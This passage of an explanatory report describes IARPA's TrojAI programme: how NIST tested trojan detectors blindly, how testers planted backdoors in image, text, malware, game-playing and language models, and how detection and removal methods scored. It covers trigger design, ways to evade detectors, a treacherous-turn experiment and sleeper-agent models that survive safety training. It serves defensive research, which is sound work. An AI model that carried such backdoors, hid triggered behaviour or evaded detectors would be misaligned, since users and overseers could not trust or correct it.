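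The staffing estimate in the call is the best guide to the programme's intended scale. Split equally among four teams, it comes to two or three senior researchers per team, working one day a week, and four or five students or postdoctoral researchers. The total is between 24 and 30 people, close to the 33 performers who signed the final report. Applicants also had to budget for computing, either as equipment or as rented cloud time. The estimate covered only the original two years, before IARPA added the second phase and before the teams had to run their detectors on language models with billions of parameters, so the final cost could have been much higher than the 2019 plan implied.

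## How did NIST and the other test teams evaluate TrojAI's detectors?

NIST ran the performers' detectors on its own computers, against AI models the performers had never seen, and posted the scores on a public website. The programme called this "sequestered" evaluation because the test data never left NIST. The evaluation required many models, and the testers had to know which ones contained a trojan. The test teams therefore trained 19,264 models, about half of them with a trojan.

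### The four test teams

The final report has 33 authors from the performers and 36 from the test teams. Of the test-team authors, twelve worked at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), eleven at NIST, seven at Sandia National Laboratories and six at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI).

NIST ran the test computers and the leaderboard, and trained many of the models. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, a NIST presentation by Majurski, Juba and colleagues (2020), described TrojAI as a collaboration between NIST, IARPA and APL. It did not mention SEI or Sandia, which may have joined the testing later.

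APL probably designed the tests that used game-playing agents, since the final report's account of those tests relies on a paper by Chace Ashcraft of APL. SEI wrote the report's section on planting trojans by editing a language model's weights directly, a method that needs far fewer examples than retraining. Keltin Grimes of SEI and colleagues used this method to plant trojans triggered by a topic, such as computer science, instead of a particular word. SEI also studied whether detectors can find trojans that work only some of the time.

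Sandia's role is less clear. IARPA lists it as a testing partner, but Reese and colleagues name only NIST, APL and SEI as the groups that experimented on the submitted detectors.

### One submission, from upload to score

A team first registered with NIST and named a contact at its institution, so that NIST knew whom to call if the software did anything strange. NIST's *Submission*, a page of instructions for participants, and the final report describe what happened next:

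1. The team packs its detector into a container, a single file that also holds all the software libraries the detector needs.
2. It uploads the container to Google Drive and shares it with NIST's account.
3. NIST's server checks the account about every ten minutes. Security policy forbids incoming connections, so the server has to collect the submissions itself.
4. The server copies the container into a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the system, with no network access.
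5. The server gives the detector one model at a time. For each model, the detector writes a single number to a file, its estimate of the probability that the model contains a trojan.
6. The server compares these numbers with the right answers, calculates the scores and updates the leaderboard.

The isolation protected government computers from code NIST had not checked, and it prevented a detector from sending the hidden models to its developers over the internet. NIST also suppressed any messages the detector printed during the official run, since these could have carried information about the models. A team whose software failed on a hidden model therefore had little information about why. NIST's *System Architecture* describes a second queue for debugging, the "smoke test server", which ran detectors for up to 30 minutes on a small public set of models.

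Official runs had a time limit too. When the third round opened in October 2020, *Round 3 is Now Live!* (Kulp-McDowall, 2020), a notice from IARPA's technical support staff, announced an increase from 24 to 36 hours. But the number of test models had doubled from 144 to 288, so the average time for each model fell from 10 minutes to 7.5. If a detector ran out of time, NIST entered 0.5 for every model it had not reached, the same as a guess. The limit constrained trigger inversion, which needs much more computing than weight analysis.

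### Why the teams could not take the test home

IARPA wanted software that an agency could run without the experts, so NIST did not send the test models to the performers and ask for their answers. That would have been much easier for the researchers, who could have watched their software run and fixed it when it failed. But they could also have examined the doubtful models themselves and corrected the detector's answers, and a high score would then have shown only that experts with good software could find trojans.

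People could have improved the results in this way, as Carnegie Mellon's XAI team found with its tool for examining poisoned classifiers. Reese and colleagues also point out that someone who looks at a model's inputs and outputs may be able to work out how the trojan behaves, but this kind of detection was outside the programme's scope.

The stricter test required more software engineering from the performers. Research code often works only when its developer is there to restart it, adjust a setting or notice a missing file. A detector submitted to NIST had to run unattended on a computer its developers could not access. NIST supplied sample code to copy, but finding a fault could still be slow. The team had to rebuild the container, upload it, wait up to ten minutes for the server to find it, wait for the run, and then wait for the next update to see an error message.

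From the ninth round, in January 2022, each container also had to list its adjustable settings, with the permitted range of each, and describe its detection technique. It needed a "configure" mode as well, in which the detector could retrain itself on a new set of models. NIST wanted to test how much the settings mattered and to let other people adapt a detector to their own models. Teams could try an idea on the same hidden models without meeting all these requirements, but the result did not count as an official score.

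### How the testers planted trojans

The first rounds used traffic sign classifiers. The testers placed pictures of signs on street photographs, added a coloured polygon to some of the signs as the trigger and changed the labels on those images. Some networks had up to four triggers, each with its own effect.

The testers often put the polygon on other kinds of sign as well and left those labels correct, so that the network had to learn a particular combination of polygon and sign, not just the polygon. Other triggers depended on position or colour. A polygon might work only in the lower left of the sign, or only if it was red. "Instagram triggers" changed the colour of the whole picture, like a photo filter, which made them hard to detect by looking for a small suspicious patch.

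Good clean models were just as important. If a badly trained network keeps mistaking one sign for another, a detector may understandably flag it as trojaned. Attackers can also fool an ordinary network after it has been trained by using an adversarial example, an input altered to cause a mistake, and that mistake can look the same as one caused by a trojan's trigger. The testers therefore tried to make all the models accurate and hard to fool.

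The early rounds had problems. IARPA moved on from the second round partly because of concerns about false alarms, according to Kulp-McDowall. The third round used the same kinds of model but added adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist altered inputs. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, the data page for the first round, warns that a software bug left four of the training models without a trigger although they were labelled "poisoned".

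The testers also discarded trojans that did not work well enough. In the April 2024 round on large language models, every trigger in a trojaned model had to have an attack success rate (ASR) above 0.95, meaning that the model showed the hidden behaviour on more than 95% of inputs containing the trigger. Over the whole programme, the testers did not use 28,235 of the models they made, either because the models missed the standard for their round or because the testers had made more than they needed.

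Strict standards made the right answers clear but excluded realistic attacks in which the trigger works only occasionally. An attacker who can try a trigger many times, or on many users, may accept that success rate, and planting a weaker trojan can take fewer poisoned examples. SEI later used some of the leftover models to study such attacks.

### From traffic signs to language models

NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 27 rounds after an initial "round0", and the final report gives the number of models in each.

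| Kind of model | Rounds | First and last round | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 6 | June 2020, June 2024 | 6,790 |
| Language tasks, before large language models | 6 | March 2021, August 2023 | 6,882 |
| Object detection | 2 | July 2022, February 2023 | 918 |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | December 2022, December 2024 | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | July 2023, October 2024 | 1,912 |
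| Large language models | 3 | April 2024, October 2024 | 194 |

Large language models made up 1% of the models but a quarter of the stored data, 815 of 3,259 gigabytes. The largest had nine billion parameters, while some of the cybersecurity models were small networks with a few layers. The testers had trained the early image classifiers from scratch. Doing the same for large language models would have cost too much, so they modified published ones.

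This change made trojans easier to find by weight analysis in one respect, though the newer models' larger size created other difficulties. Networks trained from scratch start from different random numbers and end up with very different weights, so it is hard to pick out a trojan by comparing them. Modified copies of one published model stay close to the original, so a detector can examine what has changed.

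Object detectors draw a box around each thing they find in a picture, so the testers could plant new kinds of faults in them. A trigger could move, relabel or delete a box, or add a false one. In one example, a patch on a zebra made the model miss that animal but still find the rest of the herd.

#### Agents and lava

In the reinforcement learning rounds, the testers planted trojans by changing the rewards. The first of these rounds, LavaWorld, used an agent that crosses a grid and dies if it steps into lava. The agent normally earned its reward by reaching a green square. When the testers altered the numbers it received about its surroundings, they rewarded it for entering the lava instead, and it learned to enter it whenever it saw altered numbers.

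The next round used a trigger that could occur in the world itself, five squares of lava in a cross, because an attacker outside a real machine would find it hard to change the signal between a sensor and the AI. Lava now appeared at random, so a cross was possible but rare. In a later game the trigger was a pattern of wall colours, which the agent had to remember when it chose a direction further on. The last of the four rounds used a simulated wheeled robot. Other moving objects could set off the trojan by flanking or following the robot, which then drove towards an obstacle it normally avoided.

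The testers also looked for a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that behaves well until its overseers can no longer stop it. They set up simple games whose rewards favoured such a change of behaviour, but no agent developed it during ordinary training. They could easily plant the behaviour deliberately. They tested only small agents in simple games, so the negative result is weak evidence about more capable systems.

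#### Malware and advertisements

The cybersecurity models had to separate harmful files or network traffic from harmless ones. For the PDF round, the testers used 9,000 harmless documents and 10,982 malicious ones, and described each by 135 measurements, such as the number of pages. They added the trigger to some of the harmless documents and kept the correct labels, so checking the labels would not have exposed the attack. The model learned to associate the trigger with harmless files, so an attacker could add the same trigger to malware to get it past the model.

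The triggers also had to be physically possible. The testers kept an altered set of measurements only if a real PDF could have produced it. For network traffic, they changed only the content of a data packet, not the header, which contains its destination address.

The first text triggers were words or short phrases. Random words were unlikely to appear by accident but easy for a reader to notice, while common phrases were harder to notice but more likely to appear by accident. A large language model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the last two words when given "mercury". A detector could exploit this by giving the model single words and checking what followed.

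For the later rounds, the testers used a Llama model to write responses that changed in meaning when the trigger was present. One trojaned model answered the question correctly and then shifted to advertising a fictional product. It could write new advertisements to suit new questions, so a detector could not search for one fixed sentence.

### Training, test and holdout models

The testers divided the models in most rounds into three sets. The training models were public and came with the right answers. NIST kept the test models hidden and used them for the leaderboard. It also kept a holdout set to check whether a detector that did well on the test models would do well on similar ones.

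A holdout set was necessary because a team can learn something about the hidden answers from each score. Suppose a team changes its answer for one of 100 test models from 0.5 to 0.9 and leaves the others alone. Its average log score improves by 0.006 if that model has a trojan and worsens by 0.016 if it is clean, so the team can tell which it is. Even without trying to cheat, a team that keeps whichever changes raise its score will gradually fit its detector to the test models.

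Performers could submit about every 12 hours, depending on how busy the server was, though the 2019 call had planned for once a week. The limit was mainly meant to protect the server from overload, but it also slowed this kind of learning. At the end of the first round, NIST took every detector that had met the target and ran it on the holdout models. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion*, the results notice, reported that several met the target again and concluded that the teams had not collectively overfitted to the test. Later, NIST kept old rounds open and used the holdout sets only when the testers asked for them. The three rounds on large language models had no holdout set.

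The testers also made the training sets smaller, to push teams towards detectors that needed fewer examples. The first round had 1,000 training models and 100 test models. In March 2021, a round on sentiment classification, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative, had 1,656 training models. A round on the same task a month later had only 48 training models and 480 test models. The decline was not steady, since a network-traffic round in March 2024 had 384 training models. But in some late rounds the teams received one clean model and one trojaned model.

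For the April 2024 language-model round, NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* lists two training models, but the final report lists 12. Both list 12 test models. If half of those had trojans, there were only 36 ways to pair a trojaned model with a clean one, so a small difference between two detectors' scores was weak evidence that one was better.

A small training set is more realistic, because someone who downloads a model from the internet is unlikely to have a thousand similar models already labelled safe or unsafe. Early rounds gave performers a strong training signal, so good results there did not show that a detector would work without one.

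### Scoring a detector

The leaderboard first ranked detectors by the log score from the 2019 call, which NIST calls cross-entropy. Lower scores are better, and the target was about 0.347.

This score depends heavily on how confident a detector is when it is wrong. If it gives a clean model a 0.9 probability of having a trojan, the penalty is −ln(0.1), or 2.3. If it gives 0.999, the penalty is −ln(0.001), or 6.9. With a cut-off of 0.5, both probabilities produce the same wrong verdict.

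A few overconfident mistakes could therefore make a good detector fail. A detector that is right about 94 of 100 models and always answers either 0.001 or 0.999 has an average score of 0.415, which misses the target. Replacing those answers with 0.1 and 0.9 lowers the score to 0.237, so the detector passes, although it has not learned anything new about trojans. Performers soon discovered this trick, known as clipping. According to Reese and colleagues, performers also spent a lot of time on calibration, which means adjusting the probabilities so that, for example, about 90% of the models rated 0.9 have trojans.

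The programme eventually made ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, its main measure. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher probability of being trojaned than a randomly chosen clean model, with a tie counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1.0 and guessing scores 0.5. In the example above, if the six mistakes are split equally between 50 trojaned and 50 clean models, ROC-AUC is 0.94 both before and after clipping.

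Detectors could rank differently on the two measures. *Cassandra* (2020), a paper on one of the early detectors, reprints results from the leaderboard of 10 June 2020. A submission from the team IceTorch had a better cross-entropy than one from the team UCF-XR (0.289 against 0.315, where lower is better) but a worse ROC-AUC (0.932 against 0.958).

ROC-AUC was the fairer choice for comparing research methods, but it doesn't show whether a detector works at a particular cut-off. A detector that gives every clean model 0.2 and every trojaned model 0.3 has a perfect ROC-AUC, yet a cut-off of 0.5 would label them all clean. A buyer checking a single model has no others to rank it against, so they need to know which cut-off to use. Cross-entropy at least rewarded detectors whose probabilities matched how often models were actually trojaned.

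From the third round, the leaderboard also showed the running time, a confidence interval for cross-entropy, and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the right answer. The Brier penalty for a single model cannot exceed 1. For the clean model in the earlier example, the penalty is 0.81 for an answer of 0.9 and 0.998 for an answer of 0.999, a much smaller gap than under cross-entropy. NIST's *Results* warned that the cross-entropy scores applied only to the set of models tested and did not measure a detector's general quality.

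### Scoring a repair

NIST used a different procedure for the two rounds on removing trojans. It gave the performer's software a model without revealing whether it had a trojan, sometimes with a few examples of ordinary or triggered data. The software returned a repaired model, and NIST tested that model on both kinds of data.

A repair can fail by leaving the trojan in place or by ruining the model. The main score, fidelity, combines the two:

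Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) ÷ ASR before × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

A repair that reduces the attack success rate from 0.95 to 0.19 and accuracy from 0.90 to 0.81 removes 80% of the attack's success and keeps 90% of the accuracy. Its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A clean model has no attack to remove, so the first factor counts as 1 and fidelity depends only on how much accuracy the model keeps. Large language models do too many things for one accuracy figure, so NIST used their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

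A repair that removed the attack completely but cut accuracy from 0.90 to 0.65 would also score 0.72, so the score alone doesn't distinguish the two repairs. The owner of a weapons system might prefer this one, while a company using the model to sort mail might prefer the other. The leaderboard listed the components of fidelity separately, and Reese and colleagues leave users to decide how much of each kind of failure they can accept.

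### Few outsiders on the leaderboard

Researchers without IARPA funding could submit to the same server and appear on the same leaderboard. In its August 2020 notice *Testing Model Versioning on STS*, IARPA shared its earlier instructions to performers because they were "relevant to non-performer teams as well".

IARPA has admitted that it attracted less participation than it had hoped. A late leaderboard, from the October 2024 round on repairing large language models, fits that account. Its table of best results had seven entries, at least five of which were from SRI's or Peraton's teams or were NIST's own sample code.

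The entry requirements probably discouraged some people. An outside team needed an institutional contact and had to do the same packaging and debugging as a performer, without a TrojAI award to pay for it. A researcher who only wanted to publish a new method could test it on NIST's public models without submitting it, but the method then did not go through the blind test that made the leaderboard scores credible.

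## What did the TrojAI teams find?

The TrojAI teams built software that could often distinguish a trojaned model from a clean one when the model was an image classifier, a small malware filter or a game-playing agent. Trojans were harder to detect in large language models, and no team found a dependable way to remove one from such a model. Most detectors either looked for traces of a trojan in a model's weights (weight analysis) or searched for an input that activated the trojan (trigger inversion).

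### Weight analysis

Planting a trojan changes some of a network's weights, and the changes can leave a statistical trace. ICSI's detector works in four steps:

1. For each layer of a model, it calculates summary figures such as the smallest, largest and average weight, and the singular values, which describe the structure of the layer's table of weights.
2. It does the same for a set of models already labelled clean or trojaned.
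3. It trains a standard classifier, such as a random forest, to separate the two groups.
4. It applies this classifier to the figures from a new model.

The detector never runs the model on an input, so it needs no pictures or text and is usually fast. According to Reese and colleagues, it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on the PDF malware filters and processed the whole set in about ten minutes. On the object detectors from February 2023, it took 34 hours and reached only 0.75.

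ICSI also tested networks of different sizes with the same data and the same type of trigger, and found that the classifier was less accurate on larger networks. A larger network has more weights, so the trojan's effect can be spread more widely and each weight changes less. It also produces more summary figures, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from.

SRI worked on a different difficulty. If someone swaps two neurons in a layer along with their connections, the network behaves exactly as before, but its weights are in different places. An attacker could shuffle the neurons to confuse a detector, so SRI designed classifiers that ignore their order. This also makes the classifier simpler. A general formula for three weights, including squares and products, has 13 coefficients. If order must not matter, four are enough:

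*f* = *a* + *b* Σ*x*<sub>*i*</sub> + *c* Σ*x*<sub>*i*</sub>² + *d* (Σ*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)²

On the PDF filters, SRI's classifier scored 0.80 when it learned from the raw weights and 0.67 when it used histograms of them. ICSI's plain statistics did better than either. Using raw weights also took too much memory for larger networks, and SRI acknowledged that other methods often outperformed its weight methods.

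Fields and colleagues at UC San Diego expected a trojan to leave a trace in the network's final layer. If the trigger works on any picture, the network has to link the attacker's chosen answer to a much wider range of features than the other answers, so that answer accumulates large positive weights. The detector adds up the weights for each answer and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the largest sum and the next largest by the full range. If the sums were 10, 11, 12, 13 and 20, *Q* would be 7 ÷ 10, or 0.7, and the last answer would look suspicious.

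The simplest version did surprisingly well, scoring 0.99 on the traffic sign classifiers of September 2022. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) treats a model's weights as one long list and uses logistic regression to draw a flat boundary between clean and trojaned models. The software first subtracts the weights of a reference model, then keeps the 1,000 weights that best separate the two groups.

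The method depends on the models having started from the same weights. Among image classifiers trained from random starting weights, it scored 0.54 on one group and 0.44 on another, no better than guessing. Sorting the weights by size, which removes the effect of neuron order, raised those scores to 0.87 and 0.90. But sorting also discards each weight's position, and it lowered a perfect score to 0.80 on one group of September 2022 models.

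Indiana's detector combined summary statistics, histograms and singular values. The Indiana researchers pointed out that this kind of analysis gives only a probability. It does not produce a trigger that an investigator could show as proof. An attacker who knows which statistics a detector uses can also try to keep them normal.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion can supply that proof. For an image classifier, the basic search goes as follows:

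1. Take some clean pictures and choose an answer that an attacker might want.
2. Add a patch to the pictures and calculate how changing each of its pixels would affect the model's score for that answer.
3. Adjust the patch to raise the score while keeping it small, and repeat until most of the pictures get the chosen answer.
4. Search again for the other answers. If one of them needs an unusually small patch, somebody may have planted it.

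A full search for every answer is slow. Purdue and Massachusetts developed K-Arm, which works on one answer at a time and favours those whose patches are shrinking quickly. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two well-known methods. In one trojaned model, the patch for the attacker's answer was still larger than many others in the fifth round, but K-Arm found that answer because its patch was shrinking fast.

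SRI and Stony Brook improved the search for triggers. Their TopoTrigger method favours patches that form one connected shape, as a sticker would, and produces several different candidates in case the first is wrong. SRI's TIJO method is for models that take both pictures and text, where a trojan may need a trigger in each. It searches for both triggers together and raised ROC-AUC on such models from 0.6 to 0.92.

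Some patches also make clean models misclassify images. Purdue's Ex-Ray checks whether a suspected trigger merely adds features that ordinarily distinguish two classes. For example, if Alex and Brian differ only in their noses, pasting Brian's nose onto a picture of Alex will make a face recogniser label the picture "Brian", even if the model has no backdoor. Adding this check to an existing scanner improved its accuracy by 17% to 41%.

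Text needs a different approach from images because software can change a pixel's colour gradually but cannot change one word gradually into another. Purdue's PICCOLO represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those. It then tests whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of the likely words. PICCOLO reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models.

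The search is much larger for object detectors because the trigger may affect any of the many boxes in a picture. In the 2022 round, NIST allowed ten minutes per model, while several existing scanners needed 50 hours on average. Purdue's ODSCAN starts with all the boxes, drops those that respond weakly and finishes in a few hundred seconds.

For large language models, the Purdue group switched from searching for the trigger to searching for the hidden response. Its method, BAIT, tries each token (a word or piece of a word) as the start of a response and checks how the model continues it after various ordinary prompts. A clean model's continuation depends on the prompt, but a trojaned model given the first token of its hidden response tends to complete that response whatever the prompt. On 125 language models, including three the group trained through OpenAI's commercial service, BAIT averaged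 0.98, compared with 0.61 for earlier methods.

Searches for a trojan's trigger work best when the trigger is small and consistent and the trojan tolerates slight changes to it, because the software can then approach the trigger step by step. The performers used a technique called GRASP to show that an attacker can remove this tolerance and evade such detectors. Indiana's theoretical work also suggests that precise triggers are harder to detect, because a precise trigger with few side effects leaves a smaller difference between the trojaned model and a clean one.

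### Results by kind of model

The table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues report under each method in rounds from 2022 onwards.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| LavaWorld agents, 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LavaWorld agents with random lava, 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
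| Android malware, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | Not reported | 1.00 |

In the earlier rounds on images and text, from 2020 to January 2022, Purdue's trigger inversion scored between 0.90 and 0.94.

Weight analysis did much worse in the 2023 object detection round, where the models were more varied than in 2022. The 2022 models had two designs and one source of data, so a classifier could learn what a normal model looked like. The linear method's score fell from 0.96 in 2022 to 0.52 in 2023, while ODSCAN still reached 0.93 in 2023.

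Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds. The table supports this only in part, because weight analysis did as well or better in several rounds, and some of the high scores in the right-hand column come from methods that do not reconstruct a trigger. SRI's detector for game-playing agents measures how strongly each part of the scene affects the agent's choices. Nearby lava deters a clean agent but may not deter a trojaned one.

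Both methods struggled with network traffic. In the last round on Windows malware, in August 2024, the five best detectors averaged only 0.72.

### Did the detectors work outside their own rounds?

NIST took detectors from three image rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, and ran each on the models from the other two rounds, where many did poorly. ARM and UC San Diego's December 2020 detectors did well on that round's models and badly on the others. SRI's February 2021 detectors had the same problem. The Purdue group, which then entered with Rutgers University, improved over time, and some of its February 2021 detectors also worked well on the August models and fairly well on the December ones.

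The testers also looked for overfitting, where a detector memorises its examples instead of learning what trojans have in common. Three of the Purdue group's early submissions in February 2021 did very well on the public training models but poorly on the hidden ones. The next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and it met the round's target. Teams did not score much better on the leaderboard's test models than on the holdout models, so they do not seem to have learned the hidden answers through repeated submissions.

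All three rounds used image classifiers, so this was a fairly easy test of generality. The testers also attempted a harder one by running older detectors on the September 2022 models, but the detectors could not load the models because the software library PyTorch had changed.

### Training settings

NIST also examined which properties of a model caused detectors to make mistakes. For each good detector, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict the detector's successes and failures from the model's known properties, such as its design, trigger and training time. They then calculated how much each property contributed to the tree's predictions.

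The model's design and source data usually had little effect on detectors' accuracy, but training settings often had a large effect. In the 2022 object detection round, detectors correctly classified 94% of the models trained for fewer than four passes through the data and 75% of the others. The type of trigger could matter even more. In a January 2022 text round, detectors were right 32% of the time on models that pick out names and had a phrase as the trigger, and 86% of the time on all other models.

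Some findings contradicted one another. In February 2021, trojaned models with lower accuracy were harder to classify, but in September 2022, detectors made more mistakes on models with higher accuracy. Both the detectors and the models had changed between those rounds. NIST also had only around 300 models in February 2021, when the settings allowed about 900 million combinations. The results can help researchers design the next experiment, but they do not establish that a setting causes a detector to fail.

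### Natural trojans

A model can acquire something like a trojan without an attacker. If most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass, it may learn to label pictures of grass as "cow", and someone who notices can exploit the mistake. Reese and colleagues call such flaws natural trojans. APL, one of the test teams, preferred "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies that somebody intended the behaviour.

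APL looked for candidates by taking each team's best detector in a round and picking out the clean models that at least half of these detectors wrongly flagged. These made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models in nine of the first twelve rounds. The other three rounds each had at most two such models.

APL then compared the candidates with randomly chosen groups of clean models. In several rounds, the candidates had gone through stronger adversarial training. In a March 2021 text round, half of the 36 candidates had been trained on the same collection of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 that the testers used.

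A false alarm shared by several teams does not prove that a model has an exploitable flaw. Grocery reviews may simply have been unlike the data used to develop the detectors. APL's result is also somewhat at odds with Purdue's finding that natural triggers are common in models without adversarial training. However, Purdue studied patches that worked on clean models, while APL studied clean models that several detectors wrongly flagged.

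The distinction between accidents and attacks may matter less to a buyer than to an investigator. A self-driving car that misreads a sign because of a yellow sticker is dangerous whether or not anyone planned it. But a detector that cannot separate accidents from attacks is of little help to a buyer who wants to know whether a supplier sabotaged the model.

### Large language models

Purdue and SRI both had a perfect ROC-AUC in the April 2024 round on large language models. SRI expected a trigger and its response to be a rare pair that the model had memorised, so its method looked for sequences memorised unusually well.

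This was a favourable test, with only 12 hidden models and triggers that almost always worked. The testers later reran four detectors that had perfect scores in a language-model round on 12 models with weaker trojans, and the worst of the four scored close to chance.

In the October 2024 round, no detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.6. Their cross-entropy was above 1.0, so they would have scored better on that measure by giving every model a 0.5 probability of containing a trojan. One likely reason is that some trojans now made the model write a new advertisement for each question, while BAIT looks for a fixed response and SRI's method looks for a memorised one.

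### Removing a trojan

Indiana's best-known removal method is selective amnesia, or SEAM. The owner first retrains the suspect model on clean examples with random labels, so that it forgets both its proper task and the trojan. The owner then retrains it on a small set of correctly labelled examples to restore its performance on the proper task. Because these examples contain no triggers, the trojan should not return. The owner does not need to know what the trigger is.

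UC San Diego found that trojans disturb the symmetry that normally develops in the weights of a network's final layer, so it replaced those weights with a fixed, symmetrical pattern and retrained the rest of the network. Boston University blurred input images to smooth away sharp-edged triggers.

SRI's method compares a network's internal signals for a new picture with its signals for 300 reference pictures, and corrects any signals that look wrong. In the June 2024 round on repairing image classifiers, it reached a fidelity of 0.94 or 0.97 (Reese and colleagues give both figures), compared with 0.52 for simply removing suspicious weights. SRI had trained its software on 288 street sign classifiers, half of them trojaned, which is more help than most model owners would have. When the reference pictures did not match the model's subject, the trojan still worked 29% of the time, compared with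 18% when they did.

Repairing language models went much worse. In the October 2024 round, the best of the seven listed entries had a fidelity of 0.52, and NIST's own example software came third with 0.45. Even these scores overstate how well the software repaired models, because fidelity gives full marks for leaving a clean model alone. The leaderboard's averages imply that about 43% of the test models were clean, so software that returned every model unchanged would have scored about 0.43. NIST's example scored only slightly higher, and three entries scored lower.

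Judging by the scores, the best entry still left triggers working 66% of the time, down from roughly 80%. Another entry, from SRI and Stony Brook, reduced the rate to about 41%, but it did so by ruining the models, which scored 0.25 on the MMLU knowledge test after repair, no better than guessing.

Reese and colleagues describe research on "sleeper agents", language models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

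### What remained unsolved, and later work

Reese and colleagues credit TrojAI with helping to turn AI trojans from "an academic curiosity into a recognized national security concern". They also write that removing trojans completely is still an unsolved problem, and that large language models are a "security crisis" because traditional detection can't cope with the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new triggers. The success they claim is therefore mainly in research. TrojAI produced thousands of test models, several strong detectors for smaller systems and good evidence of where those detectors fail, but it did not give agencies a reliable way to check or clean a language model from an unknown source.

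*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), published after the teams finished, describes software that monitors a model in use. It measures how far the meaning of each response differs from a safe baseline, and it inserts questions with known answers to check whether the model still answers them normally. The system was right 92.5% of the time, and all its errors were missed detections. Unlike TrojAI's detectors, it can raise an alarm only once the model starts to misbehave.

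*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a test for hidden backdoors that, unlike weight analysis, does not require access to the model's weights. The researchers repeatedly feed the model's output back to it as the next input. In several well-known open models, this set off backdoors more reliably than repeating a fixed prompt.

The most promising result for both detection and removal comes from Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, and found that different backdoors relied on some of the same features. Suppressing these features made attacks less successful, and amplifying them produced the hidden behaviour on clean prompts, which is good evidence that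 they help cause that behaviour. Classifiers that used the features recognised kinds of backdoor that were not in their training data, and outperformed a method that compares weights.

The experiments covered three families of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, while TrojAI's largest model had 9 billion. If the finding holds, a defender would not have to guess each trigger or response separately, the step that caused problems for TrojAI's language-model detectors. But Mahmoud and colleagues claim only that many backdoors share a mechanism, and an attacker who knows about it has a reason to look for a backdoor that works differently.

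## Did the mix of performers shape the research?

The mix of performers had some effect on the research, but the agencies' choice of task and testing method probably had more. In TrojAI, combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from one team. There is weaker evidence that university researchers steered the programmes towards publishing papers, or that the work stayed on small models because no leading AI company was a prime contractor.

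### How different were the two mixes?

Universities held seven of DARPA's twelve awards but none of IARPA's four, which went to two companies and two non-profit institutes. Even so, most of the known researchers in both programmes worked at universities. SRI was a prime in both programmes, and Boston University, UC San Diego and the University of Massachusetts were partners in both, each under a different prime the second time.

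The teams differed more in their fields. DARPA's included specialists in psychology and how people use computers. TrojAI's combined machine learning with computer security, and many of their papers appeared at security conferences. Neither programme had a frontier developer (a company such as OpenAI or Google that trains the most capable models) as a prime contractor.

### Did combining teams help?

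The best evidence on diversity comes from two studies in which TrojAI's test teams combined detectors that performers had submitted. Reese and colleagues explain the expected benefit with the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 theorem about juries. If three detectors each classify 70% of models correctly and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 70% of the time, so extra detectors help only if they fail on different models.

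The first study covered the nine rounds from June 2020 to January 2022. The researchers took every detector with a cross-entropy below 0.44 on the test models (lower is better, and guessing scores 0.693). They then fitted a weighted sum of the detectors' probabilities:

combined score = *w*<sub>0</sub> + *w*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub>*p*<sub>*n*</sub>

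One version, LASSO, penalised the total size of the weights, which pushed some of them to zero and so dropped the less useful detectors. The other used a support vector machine, a more flexible method that kept every detector. Both learned their weights from the test models, so the fair comparison is on the separate holdout models.

| Round | Best single detector | LASSO | Support vector machine |
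|---|---|---|---|
| Images, June 2020 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| Images, August 2020 | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| Images, December 2020 | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| Images, February 2021 | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| Names in text, May 2021 | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
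| Mixed text tasks, January 2022 | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

A combination of detectors won five of the nine rounds, once by a tiny margin, and two combinations did worse than guessing. The test teams suspected overfitting and too much similarity between the detectors. In every round, at least two detectors gave almost the same answers, with a correlation above 0.95. Much of this similarity probably arose because teams often submitted several versions of the same software. In August 2020, the five best single detectors all came from the Purdue group.

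This study could not separate the benefit of several teams from the benefit of several detectors. The second study could, although it covered only two rounds. It used random forests, which average the verdicts of many decision trees. The researchers trained one forest on all the eligible detectors, one on a small selection from different teams, and one on each team's detectors alone. These are the cross-entropy scores on the holdout models:

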